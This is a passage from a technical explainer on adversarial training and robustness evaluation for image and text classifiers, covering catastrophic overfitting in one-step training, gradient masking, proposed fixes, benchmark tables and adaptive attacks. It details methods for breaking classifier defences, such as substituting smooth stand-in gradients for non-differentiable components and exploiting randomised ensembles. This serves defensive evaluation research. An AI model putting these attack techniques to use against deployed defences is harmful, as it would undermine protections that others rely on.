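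Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the variety explanation by training on PGD images after pushing every pixel's change out to plus or minus ε. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, and did not collapse. They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. A random start followed by a step of 10/255, clipped to the budget, changes a typical pixel by about 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with one. The full step of 8/255 reached 36.35%, even though they stopped all three kinds of run before any collapse. Together, the two experiments are convincing evidence against the variety explanation.

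### What breaks the attack inside the network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to the loss becoming highly nonlinear within the budget. This mostly restates the problem, since FGSM can only fail if the loss is nonlinear, but they also found a case where one component was responsible. They trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, small templates that slide across the image, at a budget of 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise, and had grown much larger than the others. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

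On a clean image, the filter's output was mostly negative, so the ReLU that followed turned most of it into zero. A little noise made nearly half the outputs positive, which activated parts of the network that had not contributed to the gradient at the clean image. FGSM therefore relied on a gradient that no longer applied a short distance away. The experiment shows how a single filter can defeat the attack, but not why training enlarges the filter. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible.

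Other researchers have looked for the cause in the training data. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by the size of each image's loss gradient and trained a network on each. As the attack's step size increased, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) deliberately caused the collapse by altering the images. The features responsible helped the network classify but could not make it robust on their own. Because the researchers changed the data and the collapse followed, their experiment is stronger evidence about causes than a measurement taken during an ordinary training run.

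*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a measurement showing that, after the collapse, the network had almost completely lost the features it had used for several classes at once. The paper regards this forgetting as an underlying mechanism, but it could equally be a consequence.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern in the training data. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class and that the network learns to recognize it, much as in label leaking. At a budget of 16/255, their collapsed network correctly classified 80.80% of clean test images, 76.62% of FGSM images and none of the ten-step PGD images. On the training images,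 its accuracy was at least as high with FGSM perturbations as without them.

To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favours perturbations unlike the average for their class. The network did not collapse and finished with 33.99% accuracy under PGD, which supports their account. Another of their measurements fits it less well. Perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in the stable network but overlapped completely in the collapsed one, where a pattern that identifies the class should have kept them apart. They describe the triggers as weak, which may explain the overlap but also makes the claim harder to test. The label-free attack in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also shows that leaked labels cannot explain every one-step failure.

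### Activations that outgrow the perturbation

Very large activations helped the networks in Goodfellow and colleagues' hidden-layer experiment because they made a fixed-size change to an activation matter less. For example, if a hidden unit has an activation of 2 and feeds the score with a weight of 1, an attacker who can change the activation by 1 lowers the score from 2 to 1. If the activation is multiplied by 10 and the weight divided by 10, the clean score is still 2, but the same attack lowers it only to 1.9.

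The direct term favours this change because, with the perturbation held fixed, a larger activation and a smaller weight lower the loss. But the network is no safer from someone who alters the picture. A pixel change that used to lower the activation by 1 now lowers it by 10, and the score still falls to 1.

This differs from the failures of one-step attacks on pixels. In the example, the attack finds the worst change its budget allows, so the attacked loss equals the worst-case loss both before and after the network rescales its activations. The problem is that the budget is a fixed number on a scale the network can change. Pixels have a fixed scale, so a budget on the input avoids this. Goodfellow and colleagues found that on a network whose hidden units saturate, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. They don't report how large the activations became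 or how quickly they grew.

### How the direct term gets there

Part of the explanation is that the usual classification loss cannot fall below zero. If the attacked loss is zero at some setting of the parameters, no change in them can lower the loss on those same attacked inputs, so the direct term is also zero. This holds for both robust and degenerate networks. A stop-gradient therefore removes none of the degenerate minima and can at most change which minimum training reaches.

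Training can also reach a bad state while the attack's output stays exactly the same. Let an attacker raise one pixel by δ, between 0 and 1, and let the loss be

$$L(\theta,\delta) = (1-\theta)\,\delta + 8\theta\,\delta(1-\delta)$$

As θ goes from 0 to 1, the loss at δ = 1 falls to zero, but a bump grows between δ = 0 and δ = 1. The slope at δ = 0 is 1 + 7θ, which is always positive, so FGSM returns δ = 1 at every θ. Because its output never changes, the reaction term is zero. The direct term is −1 at every θ, so gradient descent raises θ to 1.

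| θ | Attacked loss | Worst-case loss | Most harmful δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The model becomes safer up to about θ = 0.14. After that, the attacked loss keeps falling at the same rate while the worst-case loss more than doubles. FGSM training on real networks also begins with real gains, and the most harmful changes to a collapsed network's input also tend to lie inside the budget. An attack with two steps of 0.5 would still end at δ = 1 for every θ below 1, but one with ten steps of 0.1 would stop near the top of the bump.

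Label leaking is even easier to explain, because once the perturbations depend on the label, the direct term strengthens any feature that predicts the label from them, as ordinary training does with any useful feature. In the earlier toy model with the blank pixel, the direct term enlarges the cubic part of the response but also shrinks the downward slope at zero. If that slope changed sign, the pixel would start to give the wrong answer. The toy model therefore shows how a leak can grow, but it doesn't explain why the leak lasted on ImageNet.

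The suddenness of catastrophic overfitting is harder to explain, but one plausible account is a feedback loop. A slightly weaker attack puts fewer harmful inputs into training, so training does less to keep the loss low at those inputs. The loss becomes more curved there, which weakens the next attack further. The decline in the attack's direction before Pan's 75-batch drop fits this account, but no experiment has isolated the loop.

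Pan instead proposes that the weights drift into the collapsed state because the training loss barely penalizes the drift. Pan kept a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, and measured the networks on the straight line from that average to the current weights. After the collapse, moving along this line to the current weights destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value and ended no lower.

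This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, in which accuracy under FGSM doubled. The attacked loss would normally fall sharply with such a rise, and that would push training strongly towards the collapsed state. Pan also acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, so random noise can't fully explain it. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images relieved the collapse, but it tended to return, which also suggests that training is pushed towards it. Perhaps the weights cross a nearly flat region first and then descend, but nobody has measured the attacked loss at fine enough intervals within one run to tell.

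Chance may favour weak attacks for another reason. An update can flip some of the signs in the attack. If the flip strengthens the attack, the loss is high and the next updates are large, so the parameters soon move on. The parameters tend to stay where they are after a flip that weakens the attack, because the loss is low and the next updates are small. Weaknesses in the attack could then accumulate during training without any gradient pointing to them. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require following individual sign flips through training.

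## Making the training attack harder to game

One-step training fails when the network makes a single gradient misleading. A trainer can search more thoroughly for attacks, use attacks generated on other networks, penalise the curvature that misleads the attack, or change the attack's objective. Nearly all of these methods require extra computation, and none guarantees finding the most harmful input.

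### More steps and more noise

An attack with more steps is harder to mislead because it recomputes the gradient after each one. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how many steps are needed. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with between 1 and 16 steps of PGD and estimated the largest error of a straight-line approximation to the loss within a budget of 8/255. The error was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. But the number needed depends on the set-up. Andriushchenko and Flammarion successfully trained a smaller network at the same budget with two steps, each half the budget long.

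A random start costs almost nothing. For a step of size α, Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that the root-mean-square change to a pixel is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

The usual step of 1.25ε gives about 0.89ε, and they credit this shortening for the benefit. A step of 2ε gives exactly ε, because it moves every pixel to the edge of the budget wherever the pixel started. That explains why Wong and colleagues' run with a step of 16/255 collapsed despite its random start.

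At large budgets, even the usual step is too long. At 16/255, random-start training reached only 22.24% accuracy under PGD, even when stopped before the collapse, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training.

N-FGSM adds noise drawn from a range wider than the budget before taking the gradient step. Pan and Yao (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) found that training with it on CIFAR-10 took about as long as training with an ordinary random start and gave much steadier results. Over three runs, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 47.77% with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, compared with 43.09% and 5.33 points for the ordinary random start.

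### Attacks from frozen networks

A trainer can also compute perturbations on other networks whose parameters never change. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* does this for part of the training data. Half of each batch consists of attacked images, and the program randomly picks the source of the attack for each batch, either the network in training or one of two or three ordinary networks trained beforehand. The network in training cannot weaken attacks computed on the frozen networks. A trainer can compute those attacks in advance, which reduces the average computation per batch, but the method converges more slowly. Inception v3 needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 when it trained only on its own attacks.

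The paper reports tests of the networks on ImageNet with a budget of 16/256. The transferred attacks came from networks that were not used in training, and the last column gives the worst result across these attacks.

| Network and source of training attacks | Error on clean images | Error under a one-step attack on the network itself | Error under the worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
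| Inception v3, no attacks | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, itself and three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself and two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Frozen attacks lowered the error under transferred attacks and raised it under direct one-step attacks, which made up a smaller share of the training data. They also reduced gradient masking. The one-step attack on Inception v3 achieved 13% to 18% of the multi-step attack's loss, up from 7%.

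Training on attacks made against frozen networks did not protect the network from a better direct attack. Under multi-step attacks, or a random step followed by a gradient step, its error was about the same as that of the network trained only on its own attacks. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) also describes these networks as vulnerable to multi-step attacks by someone who has the parameters. An attack on a frozen network cannot get weaker as the learner changes, but it also cannot adapt to the learner's new weaknesses. The theorem in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reflects this limit, since it covers only future attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than the ones in training.

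The Inception ResNet v2 network won the first round of a 2017 defence competition with an average accuracy of 95.3%, while attackers had no access to it. The team then released the network, so attackers could target it directly. In the final round, the defence with the best worst-case result randomly perturbed each image before passing it to this network, and its accuracy was 53.6% under the strongest attack. An average and a worst case are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the first result depended heavily on the network being secret.

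### Penalising the curvature that misleads the attack

FGSM is exact when the loss is linear within the budget, so a trainer can keep the cheap attack and add a penalty for curvature. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, penalises low gradient alignment. With x + η as a random point inside the budget, the penalty is

$$\Omega = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta)\big)$$

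Training minimises the attacked loss plus λΩ. The penalty Ω depends only on the gradients' directions, so the network cannot reduce it just by shrinking the gradients. With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse even at a budget of 32/255 or, in another test, over 200 epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised λ from 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255. *SORA* (2026) uses λ = 0.2 for every network and dataset, which might make GradAlign look worse than it is at large budgets.

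The penalty contains the input gradient, so training on it requires second derivatives of the loss, just as differentiating through the attack does. Write g for the gradient at x, u for its direction, and v for the direction of the gradient at x + η. The part of Ω's gradient that comes from changes in g is

$$-\frac{1}{\|g\|}\Big(\frac{dg}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\big(I-uu^\top\big)\,v$$

The reaction term of the normalised gradient step has the same form as GradAlign's gradient but the opposite sign, and it uses the gradient at the attacked point and a different scale. Descent on the reaction term turns the attack away from the direction in which the loss rises, while descent on GradAlign turns it towards that direction. A trainer can therefore block the gradient through the attack, so that the learner can't use it to mislead the attacker, and still use the same second derivatives in a penalty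 that encourages an accurate attack.

Differentiating twice made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Pan and Yao found that GradAlign took longer than multi-step PGD training with weight averaging (35,944 seconds against 28,573) and was less robust under AutoAttack (17.87% against 19.77%).

GradAlign also checks the loss rather indirectly, using random points within the perturbation budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, such a point typically lies only 1/96 as far along the FGSM direction as the attack goes. In principle, the loss could be smooth at random points and still bend sharply along the attack's path. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not see this in their experiments, where gradient alignment closely tracked the agreement between FGSM and PGD.

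The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues searches for the point where the straight-line approximation is worst:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big|L(\theta, x+\delta) - L(\theta, x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x L(\theta, x)\big|$$

By the triangle inequality, no change δ within the budget can raise the loss by more than |δᵀ∇ₓL| + γ. Training therefore minimises

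$$L(\theta, x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{\text{LLR}}^\top \nabla_x L(\theta,x)\big|$$

where δ_LLR is the point that the search finds. The network trains on the clean image's loss and the two penalties, without the usual loss on attacked images. Both penalties contain the input gradient, so they need second derivatives too. The method also needs a smooth loss, so Qin and colleagues replaced ReLUs with a smooth approximation.

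In the example with a bump in the loss, the loss was (1 − θ)δ + 8θδ(1 − δ), with δ between 0 and 1, and FGSM training raised θ to 1, where the worst-case loss was 2. The straight-line approximation at δ = 0 is wrong by 8θδ², so γ = 8θ. Adding the penalty λγ to the FGSM loss changes the gradient with respect to θ from −1 to −1 + 8λ. Any λ above 1/8 keeps θ at 0, where FGSM is exact and the worst-case loss is 1. The best model, near θ = 0.14, has a worst-case loss of 0.88, but the penalty excludes it because its loss is slightly curved.

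In 2019, a wide residual network trained with LLR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 56.44% accuracy under a weak attack to 52.81% under the strongest one. The same network trained on PGD attacks, also with smooth activations, fell from 57.94% to 49.79%, so the weak attack ranked the two methods in the wrong order. On ImageNet, LLR reached 47% accuracy at 4/255 and was five times as fast as PGD training. Its weakness is that it also uses gradient steps to search for γ. That search could miss a network's curvature just as an attack can miss harmful inputs, and the bound holds only if γ is the true maximum.

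Pan's training method penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean image and on the attacked one. Pan found that measuring the difference from the attack's random starting point instead of the clean image made gradient masking worse. This version of the penalty rewarded the network for flattening the loss in the direction the attack used, and robustness disappeared.

Several methods need less computation than GradAlign. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) penalises the straight-line error at a one-step perturbation. Training took 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 3.3 for GradAlign, and gave almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack (44.3% and 44.1%). Vivek and Babu penalise the distance between the network's outputs on one-step and multi-step images, which targets the gap more directly. *Fast Adversarial Training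 with Noise Augmentation* (2022) first replaced gradient alignment with output alignment, then dropped alignment and kept only the noise.

### A different goal for the attacker

With all these methods, the attacker may still be trying to raise the model's training loss, usually cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is the wrong goal. The loss is an upper bound on the model's error, so it makes sense for a defender to minimise it, but an attacker can maximise it without causing an error.

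This can happen even with a linear classifier. In their three-class example, the classifier correctly labels the input with the highest cross-entropy within the budget, 0.97, but misclassifies another input with a cross-entropy of 0.92.

Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one:

$$\max_{j \ne y}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \big[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

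Here f_j is the score for class j. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the resulting input, so the two sides now have different objectives and the game is non-zero-sum. The attack, called BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. This takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

If the search is exact, a positive margin means that an adversarial example exists, and a negative one means that none does. If the search is inexact, a negative margin doesn't rule out an adversarial example. BETA therefore corrects the mismatch between loss and error, but training can still produce a network whose errors a gradient-based search misses.

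The theoretical case for a stop-gradient is also weaker when the attacker and defender optimise different objectives. Danskin's theorem removes the reaction term when the attacker maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises. At BETA's best input, the attacker can no longer raise the chosen class's margin, but cross-entropy also depends on the other classes and may still change with the input. The reaction term can therefore be nonzero even for a perfect attack. BETA training leaves this term out because it finds the perturbation first, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss with the perturbation held fixed.

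The gain in robustness was small. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ten-step attacks. At the best checkpoint, accuracy under APGD, a strong gradient attack, was 44.32% with BETA training and 44.36% with PGD training. BETA did better when training continued past that checkpoint. By the end, accuracy under 40-step PGD had fallen from 45.91% to 39.45% with PGD training, but only from 45.22% to 45.00% with BETA. Robey and colleagues attribute this slow decline on test images, called robust overfitting, to the wrong attack objective. But BETA also did about nine times as much searching per image, so the change of objective may not be the whole explanation.

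### One comparison under a common test

PGD is a poor measure of these methods' robustness because it can overstate some methods' robustness more than others'. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports an FGSM variant with 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

For their 2026 benchmark, Pan and Yao trained models with more than twenty methods for 100 epochs under the same conditions and tested them with AutoAttack. The table also includes LIET, which removes label information from training; NuAT, which penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs across a batch; and ELLE, another local linearity penalty.

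The last row shows a later method by Pan that repairs a collapse after it starts. It keeps a running average of the weights and resets the weights to that average when accuracy under PGD on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best. The underlying method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this guard and in none of four runs with it, though four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard cannot repair plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

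All results are for ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, and ± gives the standard deviation between runs.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 16.62% ± 0.54 | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 32 |
| N-FGSM (larger noise) | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 32 |
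| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 25.37% ± 0.14 | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 21.21% ± 2.37 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 26.64% ± 0.13 | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 14.41% ± 3.29 | 49 |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 21.44% ± 0.23 | 116 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 117 |
| Pan's method with the guard | 50.45% ± 0.20 | 27.15% ± 0.04 | 63 |

Ensemble Adversarial Training, LLR and BETA are not in the benchmark. Their older results come from other networks or attacks, so they don't belong in the same ranking.

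Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. That is true, but comparing them with the plain PGD row favors them, because they all use weight averaging. Weight averaging added six points to PGD on CIFAR-10 for about 1% more time. The best one-step methods roughly match PGD with weight averaging, in about half the time or less.

GradAlign was only 0.22 points more robust than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, less than the variation between runs, and took almost three times as long. This is fairly strong evidence that N-FGSM's larger noise is the better choice at this perturbation size, but it is weak evidence about 16/255.

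The benchmark also hides some collapses, because it keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. That is why plain FGSM scores 37.28% here, when it scored zero in the 2022 comparison by Li and Yu. ELLE's result suggests that this selection can fail, since two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce its mean and spread. ELLE's average under 50-step PGD was still 47.19%, so the bad run probably looked fairly robust to PGD. Pan reports a similar case, where a network kept its validation accuracy under PGD while its robustness on test images collapsed.

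### Choosing with a fixed compute budget

The unit of compute for these steps is one full FGSM training run. The ratios come from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and will differ for other models and datasets.

1. Set aside enough computation to test checkpoints with a multi-step attack during training and to test the final model with an attack that needs no gradients. Keep a running average of the weights in every case.
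2. With about 3.5 units or more for training, use multi-step PGD with sign steps. It needs less tuning than the penalties, and its results vary little between runs.
3. With one unit, use N-FGSM. With 1.3 to 2 units, try LIET or Pan's guarded method, or run N-FGSM twice to see whether the result holds up.
4. If the attacker's budget is well above 8/255, spend on more attack steps before anything else. If only two steps are affordable, add GradAlign, which prevented the collapse of two-step training at 16/255.
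5. Add attacks from frozen networks if outsiders will not have the parameters, and don't count on them if the model may leak.

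## Testing with an attacker who anticipates the defence

In training the model adapts to a fixed attack, whereas after release attackers adapt to a fixed model. A realistic test follows the second order, with the tester choosing the attack after seeing the finished defence. Researchers call such an attack adaptive, as opposed to a static attack chosen beforehand. (Google's Gemini team asks for the same kind of test for language models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).)

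Accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does. Without a mathematical proof, a good test result is therefore strong evidence only if the testers tried hard to break the model.

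### Signs that an attack is failing

Some results should not occur if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one. The multi-step attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck.
- A transferred attack does more damage than a direct one, as with the ImageNet network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The direct attack is then missing harmful inputs.
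- Random search finds harmful inputs where gradients find none. If 100,000 random points within the budget include a harmful one, a search that climbs the loss should have found one too.
- A larger budget does not lower accuracy. Every input within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, so the best attack cannot get weaker.
- Accuracy stays above zero with no budget at all. An attacker who may change every pixel freely can replace the picture with one from another class.

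These signs reveal a faulty test, but a model can be fragile without showing any of them. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, PGD does far more damage than FGSM, as it normally does. A tester who ran only FGSM would see high accuracy and nothing suspicious.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) still found these signs in classifiers for voting data. The damage from one strong attack did not rise steadily with its budget in some classifiers, and the gradients were exactly zero in others. The models with zero gradients often gave one answer a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, and the paper traces the zero gradients to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

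*DRIFT* (2025) adds a direct check on the gradient. The tester moves the input a tiny distance forwards and backwards in a random direction, measures how the loss changes, and compares the result with the slope the program computed. A mismatch means the computed gradient is wrong. Complicated defences can produce wrong gradients by accident. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Kassis and colleagues found incorrect gradients in defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise in many steps.

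A close match is weaker evidence that the gradients are informative than *DRIFT* suggests, because a gradient can be exactly right at the starting point and still lead the attack to a harmless place. The check would have found nothing wrong in the earlier toy case with a single input, where FGSM used the correct slope and still moved to the harmless edge.

### Obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking can come from training, as in the one-step failures, or from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues call the second kind obfuscated gradients, whether or not the designer intended it. It takes three forms. The defence may include a component, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. It may use randomness, so that each computed gradient differs from the last. Or it may run such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large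 during backpropagation.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budget that each paper had set. Tested without any added adversarial training, four of the seven ended at 0% accuracy, and the others at 5%, 9% and 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a related method that needs less computation kept 15% at about half the budget.

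The main technique for attacking components without a useful derivative is to replace them with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Suppose that a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture, and that the loss is twice the rounded value of one pixel. If the pixel is 0.52, it is rounded to 0.5 and the loss is 1.0. A tiny change to the pixel does not alter the rounded value, so the derivative is zero and a gradient attack leaves the pixel unchanged. But rounding changes a pixel very little, so the attacker can compute the slope as if the rounding were not there. That slope is 2, so raising the pixel should raise the loss. If the attacker can change the pixel by at most 0.06, they raise it to 0.58, the defence rounds it to 0.6, and the loss rises to 1.2.

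The attacker replaces the component with the stand-in only when computing the gradient, and still runs the real defence to see what it does with each input. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both purposes worked much less well against one defence and not at all against another. The stand-in makes the gradients slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

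A missing derivative is therefore no more protection for a defence than it was for a training attack.

Some defences withstand adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. One failed under adaptive attacks, but those that produced highly realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. Against one of the realistic models, attacks using the true gradient were the strongest or nearly so, as expected without gradient masking. At a budget of 16/255, however, a stand-in for the true gradient sometimes did better, so some masking may appear at large budgets.

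### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every defence takes skill, and researchers have little incentive to attack their own defences well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and counts an image as robust only if four different attacks all fail on it.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with a step of twice the budget and halve it whenever fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stalled. After each halving, they continue from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

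One version of PGD raises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to ignore the scale of the scores. If z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, its basic form is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If a model gives three classes the scores 3, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.41 and DLR is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every answer the same but makes the probabilities of the wrong classes too small for the computer to represent. The cross-entropy and its gradient are then exactly zero, so an attack that relies on them cannot make progress. DLR is still −0.5, and it still changes as the scores move closer together.

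Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 points. The exception was the LLR network of Qin and colleagues, whose original test had used 180 restarts and gave an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. Combining different attacks mattered a great deal for some models. One kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% under PGD on the targeted form of DLR. Another lost no accuracy under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack.

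AutoAttack is still a fixed procedure. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Once researchers choose defences by AutoAttack score, the score becomes a target, and Goodhart's law applies to it too. RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, limits this problem by excluding models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation for each input.

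### Confidence without robustness

A model's accuracy under attack can rise sharply even when its answers stay the same. Raina and colleagues took an ordinary classifier of film reviews and divided its scores by a small number, called a temperature. This pushes the classifier's confidence towards 100% without changing its answer to any text. Accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3% because the attack had so little signal to follow.

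A tester can undo this by rescaling a copy of the model with a temperature that makes its confidence match its accuracy on ordinary texts. The tester then runs the attack on the rescaled copy and tries the resulting texts on the original model.

| Classifier | Accuracy under attack | After the tester rescales confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.4% | not needed |
| The same classifier with a low temperature | 59.3% | 20.5% |
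| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) | 61.1% | 23.1% |

The classifier in the third row was trained without an attacker, so its overconfidence cannot be a learned response to one. This kind of masking can be a side effect of an optimiser's settings.

Rescaling by ordinary confidence did not always make the attack as strong as possible. It left accuracy at 27.6% for a model whose confidence Raina and colleagues had made extremely low. When they instead searched for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage, accuracy fell to 20.9%, close to the ordinary classifier's.

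Training at a high temperature, by contrast, makes the network separate the scores of different classes more widely, and the gain remained after rescaling. Accuracy under the same attack was 31.5%, compared with 21.4% without the high temperature, and clean accuracy fell by one point.

### A small network in front of a fragile one

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small, fully differentiable denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on PGD attacks, for at most one epoch and with a very small learning rate. The front end barely changed the images, and the combined models had neither of the usual causes of a blocked gradient, a component without a derivative or a long chain of computation. The method worked every time, on three datasets and several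 types of classifier.

The results below are for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In the last row, the system picks one of three such models at random each time it receives an image. The adaptive attack computes its gradients as if the front end were not there.

| System | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
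| Classifier alone | 97% | 0% | not run | 1% | not run |
| With a front end | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| Three with front ends, chosen at random | 96% | 96% | 74% (with Square Attack added) | 81% | 1% |

The second row has several of the warning signs. Random search beat the gradient attacks by a wide margin, and accuracy on models of this kind did not reach zero even when the attack could change each pixel over its whole range. For comparison, Boytsov and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary adversarial training, and the gradient attack did better, as is normal. Accuracy was 53% under PGD and 62% under an attack that estimated gradients from changes in the loss.

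The complete AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so it would have exposed the single model, but it did not expose the random ensemble. Square Attack is a random search that compares the loss at two inputs, and the comparison means little if each loss may come from a different model. Even an ensemble without front ends kept 78% accuracy under Square Attack, though plain PGD brought it down to 1%. The random choice of model defeats random search and the front ends defeat gradient attacks such as PGD, so the two together pass AutoAttack, which neither would pass alone.

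An ensemble using a classifier with mild adversarial training reached 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time scored 71.1%, so the ensemble would have looked like a large advance. Its accuracy fell to 18.2% on adversarial images built using the classifier without its front end.

This case also suggests that multi-step training is less reliable than it seemed. The paper's PGD attack used several steps, and because they were sign steps, the training gradient contained no reaction term. The front end still learned to defeat PGD without making the system safer. The reason is uncertain. Perhaps tiny updates to a front end can spoil the gradients of a frozen, fragile classifier but cannot make it robust. Full adversarial training changes the whole network over many epochs, which makes real improvement easier to achieve.

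### Training data that flattens the loss

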